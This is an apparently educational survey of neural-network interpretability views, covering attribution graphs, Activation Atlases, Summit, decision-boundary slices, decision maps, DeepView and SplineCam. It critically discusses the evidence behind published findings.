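Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced the Dallas question this way. The graph contained a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and a direct path from Dallas to Austin. They tested the graph by changing features inside the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features made the model name the capitals of other states. Replacing the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland made it answer "Sacramento". A plot might show that prompts about Dallas and Houston lie close together, but not that the model uses "Texas" as a step towards its answer.

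Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs give them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. They describe their published cases as a biased sample of successes, and say these cases prove that a mechanism exists in some contexts but not that it is common. For example, they found features for a planned rhyme in only about half of the rhyming poems they studied.

One known cause of failure is that the graphs take the attention patterns as given. When a text mentions "Aunt Sally", the model completes a later "Aunt" with "Sally". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" led to the later one, but not why the model attended to that word. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) have since added explanations of attention patterns to the graphs.

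The imitation is another source of error. When Ameisen and colleagues ran it in place of the perceptrons of an 18-layer model, without error nodes, its most likely next token matched the original model's for only half of the test prompts. Error nodes make the two models match on the prompt under study, but the models can still respond differently to a change. One layer after a change, the effects in the two models were similar (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. Experiments on the original model, like the swap from Texas to California, are therefore much better evidence than the graph alone.

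### From one prompt to the next

Ameisen and colleagues call an attribution graph only locally valid, meaning that it describes the prompt it was made for. They wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active in all of them. The model may still use the same mechanism for several of these prompts, because the training that produces the features can split one general concept into many specific ones. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat the overlap between graphs as a lower bound on how far a mechanism generalises.

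*Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Tassis and colleagues, 2026) measures the overlap using a different tracing method, which follows the signals that determine attention. Each of its 3,000 prompts names two people, then mentions one of them again as giving something away, and the model has to supply the other name. The prompts cover both orders of the names and 15 wordings, with 100 examples of each combination. For every correct answer, Franco and colleagues recorded which connections the model used, then grouped the prompts by how many connections they shared.

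None of the three models used a single circuit for the task. In GPT-2 Small the circuits formed two groups, one for each order of the names. In Pythia-160M they grouped mainly by wording, and in Gemma-2 2B neither division was sharp. A graph of one prompt may therefore represent other prompts with the same name order well in GPT-2 Small, but poorly in Pythia-160M if their wording differs. Franco and colleagues suggest studying the most typical circuit of each group, which also gives a principled way to choose examples. Grouping circuits like this is a view of the whole dataset in which each point is a circuit instead of an activation.

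### The Activation Atlas

The Activation Atlas was an earlier attempt to join the two views. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues introduced it in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* to map the whole dataset and show what the network responds to at each location on the map. They built it for InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014.

They ran one million ImageNet images through the network and recorded the activations of one layer at one random patch of each image. They placed these lists in the plane with UMAP, drew a grid over the result and averaged the activations within each cell. Finally, they generated an image for each cell by adjusting its pixels until the network's activations pointed in the same direction as the cell's average. If $v$ is the average and $h$ the activations that the generated image produces, the adjustment increases

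$$\frac{(h \cdot v)^{n+1}}{(\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert)^n}$$

With $n = 0$ this is the ordinary dot product, and larger values of $n$ put more emphasis on direction. Each cell is also labelled with the class it supports most, as estimated from gradients.

In the atlas of a middle layer, animal heads, fur, legs and patches of ground form neighbouring regions. Sand and water are separate there, and both support the class "sandbar". In the last layer before the output, a single icon combines sand and water.

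Carter and colleagues also used the atlas to make predictions they could test. They compared the cells that support "scuba diver" with those that support "snorkel" and noticed a round, shiny, metallic shape on the scuba side whose strongest label was "steam locomotive". They guessed that the network uses the same detectors for locomotives and air tanks. When they pasted a picture of a locomotive into a photo labelled "snorkel", the answer changed to "scuba diver". Adding a small baseball to a photo of a grey whale changed the answer to "great white shark", probably because the ball's red stitching resembles a shark's teeth and gums. With a larger baseball, the answer became "baseball".

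Carter and colleagues then tested ten patches for each comparison on 1,000 images of the original class. About two in five images switched to the predicted class, rising to about half with the best patch size and corner. This is good evidence that the confusion is not limited to one photo, though they chose the comparisons themselves and say that not every comparison reveals such patches. Noodles were less effective at turning a frying pan into a wok, as the weaker separation in their plot had suggested. They also tested only one network.

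Averaging the activations in a cell can be misleading. If half of the patches have the activations $(2, 0)$ and the other half $(0, 2)$, their average is $(1, 1)$, which no patch has, and the icon may show a blend of two things that never occur together. Smaller cells reduce this problem but contain fewer patches. Since UMAP determines which patches share a cell, distortion in the projection also affects the averages. Carter and colleagues warn that smooth paths on the map, such as from water through beach to rocky cliffs, may not be smooth in the layer itself. The atlases of different layers aren't aligned, and those of two slightly different networks are hard to compare.

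### Summit

*Summit*, which Hohman, Park and colleagues published in the same year, summarises single-image analyses by counting instead of averaging. For each image of a class, it records which channels respond most strongly in each layer and which channels in the previous layer contribute most to them. Channels and connections that occur in many images form a graph of the whole class. Hohman and colleagues call this an attribution graph, a term Anthropic also uses for its graphs that trace a single prompt. Generated images and typical photo patches show what each channel responds to.

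The graph for the tench, a freshwater fish, contained many channels for hands and people, because many of the tench photos show anglers holding up their catch. A saliency map of one such photo might also highlight the hands, but it wouldn't show that hands are typical of the class.

Unlike the atlas, the graph shows connections between layers and doesn't need a two-dimensional layout to combine images. But counting has a similar weakness to averaging. If half the images use a connection from channel A to channel B, and the other half use one from B to C, the graph contains a chain from A to C that no image uses.

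### How many examples it takes

Lindsey and colleagues say that the overall picture in a single attribution graph is usually clear within one to two hours, and Birardi (2025), in *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, gives about two hours for an experienced analyst. At two hours each, reading the graphs for the 3,000 prompts of Franco and colleagues by hand would take about three working years. An activation atlas takes between a few minutes and a few hours to compute, and Carter and colleagues found that 100,000 patches were often enough for one.

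An analyst who can study only a few examples has to choose them, and that choice limits what the analyst can find. If a pattern occurs in 2% of a dataset, a random sample of 20 examples has about a two-in-three chance of missing it completely. A 95% chance of seeing it even once requires 149 examples, and one instance rarely looks like a pattern. A plot of 2,000 examples would contain about 40 instances, possibly as a visible cluster. A plot of that size revealed the split between light and dark house numbers, which a saliency map of one digit would have given no reason to look for.

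For very rare cases, views of one example are more useful than views of the whole dataset. An input type that occurs once in 2,000 examples is a single dot in the same plot, and t-SNE may place it inside an ordinary cluster. In a cell of the atlas with 400 patches, one unusual patch shifts the average by only a four-hundredth of its distance from the others. Someone who already has the odd example, perhaps because the network got it wrong, can make a saliency map or an attribution graph for it. Listing the network's errors, or the points farthest from their neighbours in the layer's full activation space, is a safer way to find such cases than looking for stray dots in a projection.

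## Views of the decision boundary

A plot of 2,000 images shows where a network places those images, but the network also assigns a class to every other possible input. Boundary views show these classes. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so the boundary has far too many dimensions to draw. Instead, we choose a two-dimensional surface in the input space and show where the boundary crosses it. The methods differ mainly in how they choose the surface.

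### A flat slice through three images

The simplest surface is a plane. Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022), in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, use the plane through three images $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$. With $v_1 = x_2 - x_1$ and $v_2 = x_3 - x_1$, the input at position $(\alpha, \beta)$ of the picture is

$$x(\alpha,\beta) = x_1 + \alpha\, s\, v_1 + \beta\,(v_2 - p), \qquad p = \frac{v_1 \cdot v_2}{v_1 \cdot v_1}\,v_1, \qquad s = \max\Big(1, \frac{|v_1 \cdot v_2|}{v_1 \cdot v_1}\Big)$$

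Subtracting $p$ makes the two axes perpendicular, and $s$ widens the frame if the third image lies further along the first axis than the second image does. The printed formula for $s$ omits the division by $v_1 \cdot v_1$, without which $\alpha = 1$ would usually not correspond to $x_2$. Inputs at $(0,0)$, $(4,0)$ and $(1,3)$, for example, would appear at $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0.25,1)$. The network classifies a grid of points with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ between −0.1 and 1.1, and the colour of each point shows the predicted class.

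Most points in such a slice are blends of images, such as a frog overlaid on an aeroplane, and many have no correct class. Planes further from real images show even less of the decision boundary. When Somepalli and colleagues shuffled the pixels of the three images or chose every pixel at random, the slices were almost uniform. A DenseNet, for example, classified all the random images as birds.

They also prove that a sufficiently smooth network must behave like this. Suppose an output between 0 and 1 changes by at most $L/\sqrt{n}$ per unit of distance, where $n$ is the number of pixel values. For a random image, the output is then within $t$ of its median with a probability of at least

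$$1 - \frac{L}{\pi t \sqrt{n}}\, e^{-2\pi n t^2/L^2}$$

For $n = 3{,}072$, $t = 0.1$ and $L = 5$, this is about 99.99%. For $L = 50$ it is negative, so the theorem guarantees nothing. Even at $L = 50$, the input would have to move a distance of at least 1.1 for the output to go from 0 to 1, and much smaller changes make many image classifiers misclassify. The experiments with random pixels are therefore better evidence than the theorem.

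### Do retrained networks draw the same regions?

Somepalli and colleagues trained each network design several times from different random starting weights. To compare two networks, they took slices through 500 random triples of training images, with 2,500 points per slice, and calculated the share of points that both networks put in the same class.

| Design | Test accuracy | Agreement between retrained networks |
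|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 95.30% | 83.74% |
| VGG-19 | 93.13% | 80.92% |
| Vision transformer | 75.49% | 75.13% |
| MLPMixer | 82.04% | 66.51% |

Somepalli and colleagues see strong similarities between training runs, especially for wide convolutional networks. But the networks agree less on points between images than on the images themselves. Two ResNets that each misclassify 4.7% of the test images must agree on at least 90.6% of them, yet they agree on only about 84% of the points in the slices.

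Convolutional networks of different designs produced similar decision regions, while the vision transformer, the MLPMixer and a fully connected network produced noticeably different ones. Somepalli and colleagues conclude that ResNet-18 and the vision transformer make similar predictions on test data but have very different boundaries. However, the two networks' accuracies were 95% and 75% respectively, so they must disagree on at least a fifth of the test images, which contradicts the claim that their predictions are similar. Part of the difference in their boundaries may only reflect that the transformer had learned less.

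In a second experiment, Somepalli and colleagues used slices to investigate why test error can rise and then fall again as networks get wider. They gave 20% of the training images wrong labels and trained ResNet-18 at different widths. Test error peaked at about a sixth of the standard width, where the network could only just fit all the labels. At that width, the slices broke up into many small regions, which changed from one training run to the next.

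In wider networks the regions were smooth again. The areas around mislabelled images grew even as the test error fell, so these areas can't be the main cause of the peak. The small, unstable fragments are a better explanation. Counting regions in a slice may give too high a number, though, because regions that are separate in the slice may be connected outside it, just as a plane can cut a doughnut in two separate discs.

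### Maps that include every example

A slice contains only three images. A decision map tries to include the whole dataset, an approach that Rodrigues, Telea and others have developed since 2018. Wang, Machado and Telea (2023), in *Quantitative and Qualitative Comparison of Decision Map Techniques for Explaining Classification Models*, compare three versions. They share these steps:

1. Project the dataset to a plane, for example with t-SNE or UMAP.
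2. Construct an inverse projection, a function that turns any position in the plane into an input. It can be a second neural network that learns to reproduce each example from its projected position.
3. Use the inverse projection to turn every pixel of the picture into an input, run the classifier on that input, and colour the pixel by the predicted class.

The second step has no unique solution. Suppose the data have three coordinates and the projection drops the third. The pixel at $(2, 3)$ could stand for $(2, 3, 0)$, $(2, 3, 1)$ or any other point on the line through them. If the classifier predicts A whenever the third coordinate is above 0.5, the pixel's colour depends on which of these points the inverse projection returns. t-SNE doesn't provide even a line of candidates, because it assigns positions only to the examples and not to the points between them.

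*LCIP* (Wang, Dennig and colleagues, 2026) lets users control this freedom. Its inverse projection takes a position in the plane and 16 more numbers that represent the information the projection lost. By changing those numbers with a slider, a user can make the dog at one position smile instead of frown. An ordinary decision map would show the classifier's prediction for only one of these dogs.

*Fundamental Limitations of Inverse Projections and Decision Maps* (Wang and Telea, 2024) found that inverse projections always produce something like a surface, no matter how many dimensions the data have. A decision map, like a flat slice, therefore shows only a surface within the data space. The map's surface passes closer to the data than a flat slice does, but the reader doesn't know where it runs between data points.

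### Scoring a map

One way to score a map is to project an example, map it back and measure how far the result is from the original. This is impossible in the gaps between examples, where there is no original to compare with. Another score, map accuracy, is the share of examples that land on a pixel whose colour matches the classifier's prediction for them, whether or not that prediction is correct.

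Watkin, Archambault and Telea (2026), in *ShapDBM*, calculated this for t-SNE maps of three image collections. CIFAR-4 contains four of the ten CIFAR-10 classes.

| Images | Classifier's accuracy | Map accuracy, projecting pixels | Map accuracy, projecting Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.6% | 96.8% | 91.8% |
| SVHN | 95.3% | 25.3% | 85.4% |
| CIFAR-4 | 89.9% | 49.4% | 44.4% |

For the first map of MNIST, the paper also gives 95.8%. The ordinary map of SVHN is broken up into small islands, and about three-quarters of the images are on the wrong colour. A reader could easily blame the classifier, although it is 95% accurate.

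Watkin and colleagues improve this map by projecting each image's Shapley values instead of its pixels. A pixel's Shapley value is its average effect on the network's output across different choices of which other pixels are present. Two images that the network classifies for similar reasons have similar Shapley values, even if one shows a light digit and the other a dark one. The inverse projection still returns images. The method took about 21 hours on SVHN, but a sample of 10,000 images gave an equally accurate map in about three hours.

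This inverse projection often produces poor images. Those for SVHN have muted colours, and those for CIFAR-4 don't resemble the originals. Watkin and colleagues argue that this is an advantage, because the map explores inputs further from the data. But a classifier's output for an unrecognisable image is weak evidence of how it treats recognisable ones, and the random-pixel slices suggest that networks' behaviour far from real images is fairly uninformative.

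The SVHN map has several separate regions for the digits 3 and 7, which again correspond to light and dark digits. Watkin and colleagues trained a network with the Sobel filter applied only to these two classes and report an accuracy gain of 1.3%, twice what Rauber and colleagues achieved with the same kind of network by filtering every class. This result is hard to interpret, because filtering only the 3s and 7s requires already knowing which images they are. If the test images were filtered in the same way, the network could recognise a 3 or a 7 partly from the effect of the filter.

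### DeepView

Schulz, Hinder and Hammer (2019), in *DeepView*, also change what the projection preserves. They divide the straight line between two inputs $x$ and $y$ into $n$ steps, with points $p_0, \ldots, p_n$, and define the distance as

$$d(x,y) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} (1-\lambda)\, d_{\mathrm{JS}}\big(f(p_{i-1}), f(p_i)\big) + \lambda\, \lVert p_{i-1} - p_i \rVert$$

Here $f$ gives the classifier's probabilities for all classes, and $d_{\mathrm{JS}}$ measures how much they change from one point to the next. Two images of ships are close if the network classifies every blend of them as a ship. If the line between them passes through a region of cars, the probabilities change on entering and again on leaving it, which increases the distance. UMAP uses these distances to project the images, and the inverse projection returns a weighted average of learned reference images, giving the most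 weight to nearby ones.

Schulz and colleagues tested DeepView on a ResNet-20 and 300 CIFAR-10 test images by checking whether each point's five nearest neighbours in the plane predicted the network's answer for it. The neighbours did so for 96.3% of the points, compared with 18.3% when UMAP used ordinary pixel distances. This improvement is partly circular, because DeepView's distances already include the network's answers. Well-separated groups in a DeepView plot therefore aren't evidence that the classes are easy to separate.

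The background colour matched the network's prediction for 99.5% of the images used to fit the inverse projection, but only 83.3% of the images left out. Schulz and colleagues treat 83.3% as the accuracy in areas without data. This is probably too optimistic for large empty areas, since the left-out images come from the same collection and may lie close to the others.

Even so, the maps can help find specific faults. In one test, Schulz and colleagues planted a backdoor in a Fashion-MNIST classifier by adding a small pattern to some training images and changing their labels. The classifier was still 90% accurate on clean images. When they plotted 600 test images, 20 of them with the pattern, some of the points classified as trousers were unexpectedly close to the bags. They mapped positions in that area back to images and saw bags with a pattern in the top right corner.

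Wang, Machado and Telea compared decision map methods, including DeepView, in 2023 and found that none was best at everything. DeepView is slow. In a later test on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, it took about 22 minutes, while a newer method, DeepVisualInsight, took 20 seconds. Wang, Grosu and Telea point out in *Computing fast and accurate maps for explaining classification models* that the time needed to compute a map also depends on its resolution. A map of 500 by 500 pixels normally requires running the classifier 250,000 times.

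The same technique can compare networks. *UnProjection* (2021) colours each pixel by how much several classifiers agree, so a user can point at an area of disagreement and see what kind of image causes it.

### An exact boundary from flat pieces

Slices and decision maps both test a grid of points, so they can miss a region narrower than the grid spacing. *SplineCam* (Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues, 2023) computes the boundary on a flat slice exactly, up to rounding error, for networks with ReLU or similar units.

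A ReLU network's boundary is flat within each piece of the input space where no unit switches on or off. Take a network with two inputs and two hidden units,

$$h_1 = \max(0, x), \qquad h_2 = \max(0, y),$$

that predicts B if $h_1 + h_2 > 1$ and A otherwise. The units switch along the lines $x = 0$ and $y = 0$, which divide the plane into four pieces:

| Piece | Sum $h_1 + h_2$ | Boundary in this piece |
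|---|---|---|
| $x > 0$, $y > 0$ | $x + y$ | the line $x + y = 1$ |
| $x > 0$, $y \le 0$ | $x$ | the line $x = 1$ |
| $x \le 0$, $y > 0$ | $y$ | the line $y = 1$ |
| $x \le 0$, $y \le 0$ | $0$ | none |

The complete boundary runs up the line $x = 1$ to $(1, 0)$, then diagonally to $(0, 1)$, then left along $y = 1$.

SplineCam does the same for deeper networks. The first layer's units divide the slice with straight lines. Within each piece, the first layer is linear, so the second layer's units also switch along straight lines and divide the piece further. After the last hidden layer, SplineCam finds the part of the boundary in each piece by solving a linear equation. It found 132,000 pieces in 134 seconds for one layer of 1,000 units with about 8,000 inputs, and 1,000 pieces in about seven minutes for VGG16, which has 138 million weights.

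Knowing the exact boundary also makes it possible to generate inputs that lie on it. In a network trained on Fashion-MNIST, the images on the boundary between tops and trousers had features of both, as one would hope. In a network trained on MNIST, some images on the boundary between 2 and 3 were clearly 3s, so the boundary was probably in the wrong place.

The result is exact only for the chosen slice. *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (2024) describes extending the method efficiently to higher-dimensional slices as future work. The method also requires every step to be piecewise linear, which rules out sigmoid units and the attention step of ordinary transformers.

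### The distance to the nearest error

A boundary view shows how far an input would have to move, along the directions the view includes, before the network classified it differently. A plot of activations can't show this. In the one-dimensional example, $x = 0.8$ is 0.3 away from the boundary, and there are only two directions to check. An image has thousands of directions, and most of them give a misleadingly large distance.

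If the boundary is flat and its nearest point is a distance $d$ away, a line at an angle $\theta$ to the shortest route reaches it after $d/\cos\theta$. For a random direction in 3,072 dimensions, $\cos\theta$ is typically about $1/\sqrt{3072}$, or 1/55, so the boundary is about 55 times as far away as by the shortest route. Somepalli and colleagues measured distances in ten random directions per image, which is reasonable for comparing networks but not for estimating how easily someone could fool them.

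Slices and maps can both fail to show nearby adversarial examples. An image can lie in the middle of a wide region coloured for its own class while the nearest adversarial example sits just outside the plotted surface. Adding that example to the plot helps. When Schulz and colleagues did this with their CIFAR-10 map, the example appeared in a small pocket classified as cars inside the region classified as ships, and other images from the pocket still looked like ships.

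Reaching the boundary is an error only if the input's true class is still the same. If someone gradually turns a 3 into an 8, the network should change its answer at some point. A boundary view doesn't show whether the true class has changed, so someone has to look at the images to find out.

### Boundaries inside a hidden layer

The layers after a hidden layer form a classifier that takes that layer's activations as input, so we can draw its decision boundary in the space of those activations. In the one-dimensional example, the boundary is two points on the input line but the straight line $h_1 + h_2 = 0.5$ in the hidden layer. Most points on that line, such as $(0.25, 0.25)$, are irrelevant because no value of $x$ produces them.

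*DeepVisualInsight* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) uses a decision boundary to show data and predictions together over the course of training. The method records the 512 activations just before the output step of a ResNet-18, and a second network learns to project them to two dimensions and back. To colour each position in the plane, the method maps it back to 512 activations and applies the ResNet's output step to them.

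The projection has to preserve each point's neighbours, preserve its nearest points on the boundary, allow accurate reconstruction of the activations, and change little between epochs if the network changes little. To find points on the boundary, Yang and colleagues blend two images that the ResNet puts in different classes, adjusting the mixture until the two highest class scores are nearly equal.

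They used the method to follow a network trained on CIFAR-10 with wrong labels for 10% of the images. Correctly labelled images moved into the region of their class within the first few epochs. Many mislabelled images at first stayed in the region where they started, and some moved to the region of their wrong label only near the end of training. The network apparently learned the general pattern first and memorised exceptions later. Counting how many mislabelled images the network assigns to their wrong label at each epoch would test this without a projection.

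The shapes of the regions in these pictures are easy to misread. The output layer of a ResNet-18 is linear, so in the space of the 512 activations the boundary between any two classes is flat and each class occupies a single convex region. Curved boundaries or separate islands of one class appear in the picture because the inverse projection maps the picture onto a curved surface in that space.

Boundary views of language models are rare. *Targeted Visualization of the Backbone of Encoder LLMs* (2024) applies DeepView to encoder models such as BERT and adds visual cues to help users judge parts of the plot. These views are harder to interpret for text than for images, because the average of two sentences' activations may not correspond to any sentence, while a blend of two photos is still a viewable image. A model that predicts the next token also has too many classes to give each its own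 colour.

### One boundary, many hidden layers

Two networks can agree on every possible input and still have very different hidden layers. Suppose a network's last hidden layer produces the activations $h$ and its output step computes $Wh + b$. We insert a linear layer that multiplies $h$ by an invertible matrix $M$, and change the output weights to undo it:

$$Wh + b = (WM^{-1})(Mh) + b$$

Every input gets the same scores as before, so the decision boundary doesn't change. But the output step now takes $Mh$ as input, and distances between points can be very different in $Mh$ than in $h$.

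In the one-dimensional example, let the new layer compute

$$Mh = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ k & -k \end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} h_1 \\ h_2 \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} h_1 + h_2 \\ k\,(h_1 - h_2) \end{bmatrix}$$

The output step then needs only the first number. The second can be as large or as small as we like:

| $x$ | Class | New layer with $k = 10$ | New layer with $k = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
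| −0.8 | B | (1.00, −9.98) | (1.00, −0.01) |
| 0 | A | (0.00, 0.00) | (0.00, 0.00) |
| 0.8 | B | (1.00, 9.98) | (1.00, 0.01) |

With $k = 10$, the two pieces of B are 20 apart, and each is closer to A than to the other piece. With $k = 0.01$, they are 0.02 apart and look like a single cluster. A scatter plot or a table of distances would show this difference, but the two networks would look the same in any slice, decision map or exact boundary drawn in the input space. A linear probe wouldn't reveal the difference either, because any flat cut in one network's layer has an equivalent in the other's.

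ReLU networks don't need an extra layer for this. Humayun and colleagues point out that multiplying one layer's weights and biases by a positive constant and dividing the next layer's weights by it leaves the network's function unchanged. This also works for each unit separately, so we can stretch some axes of the layer and shrink others.

A single network's activations can also change without changing its answers. Humayun and colleagues mention attacks that alter an input to change its activations while keeping it on the same side of the boundary. In a boundary view, the altered input would look as harmless as the original.
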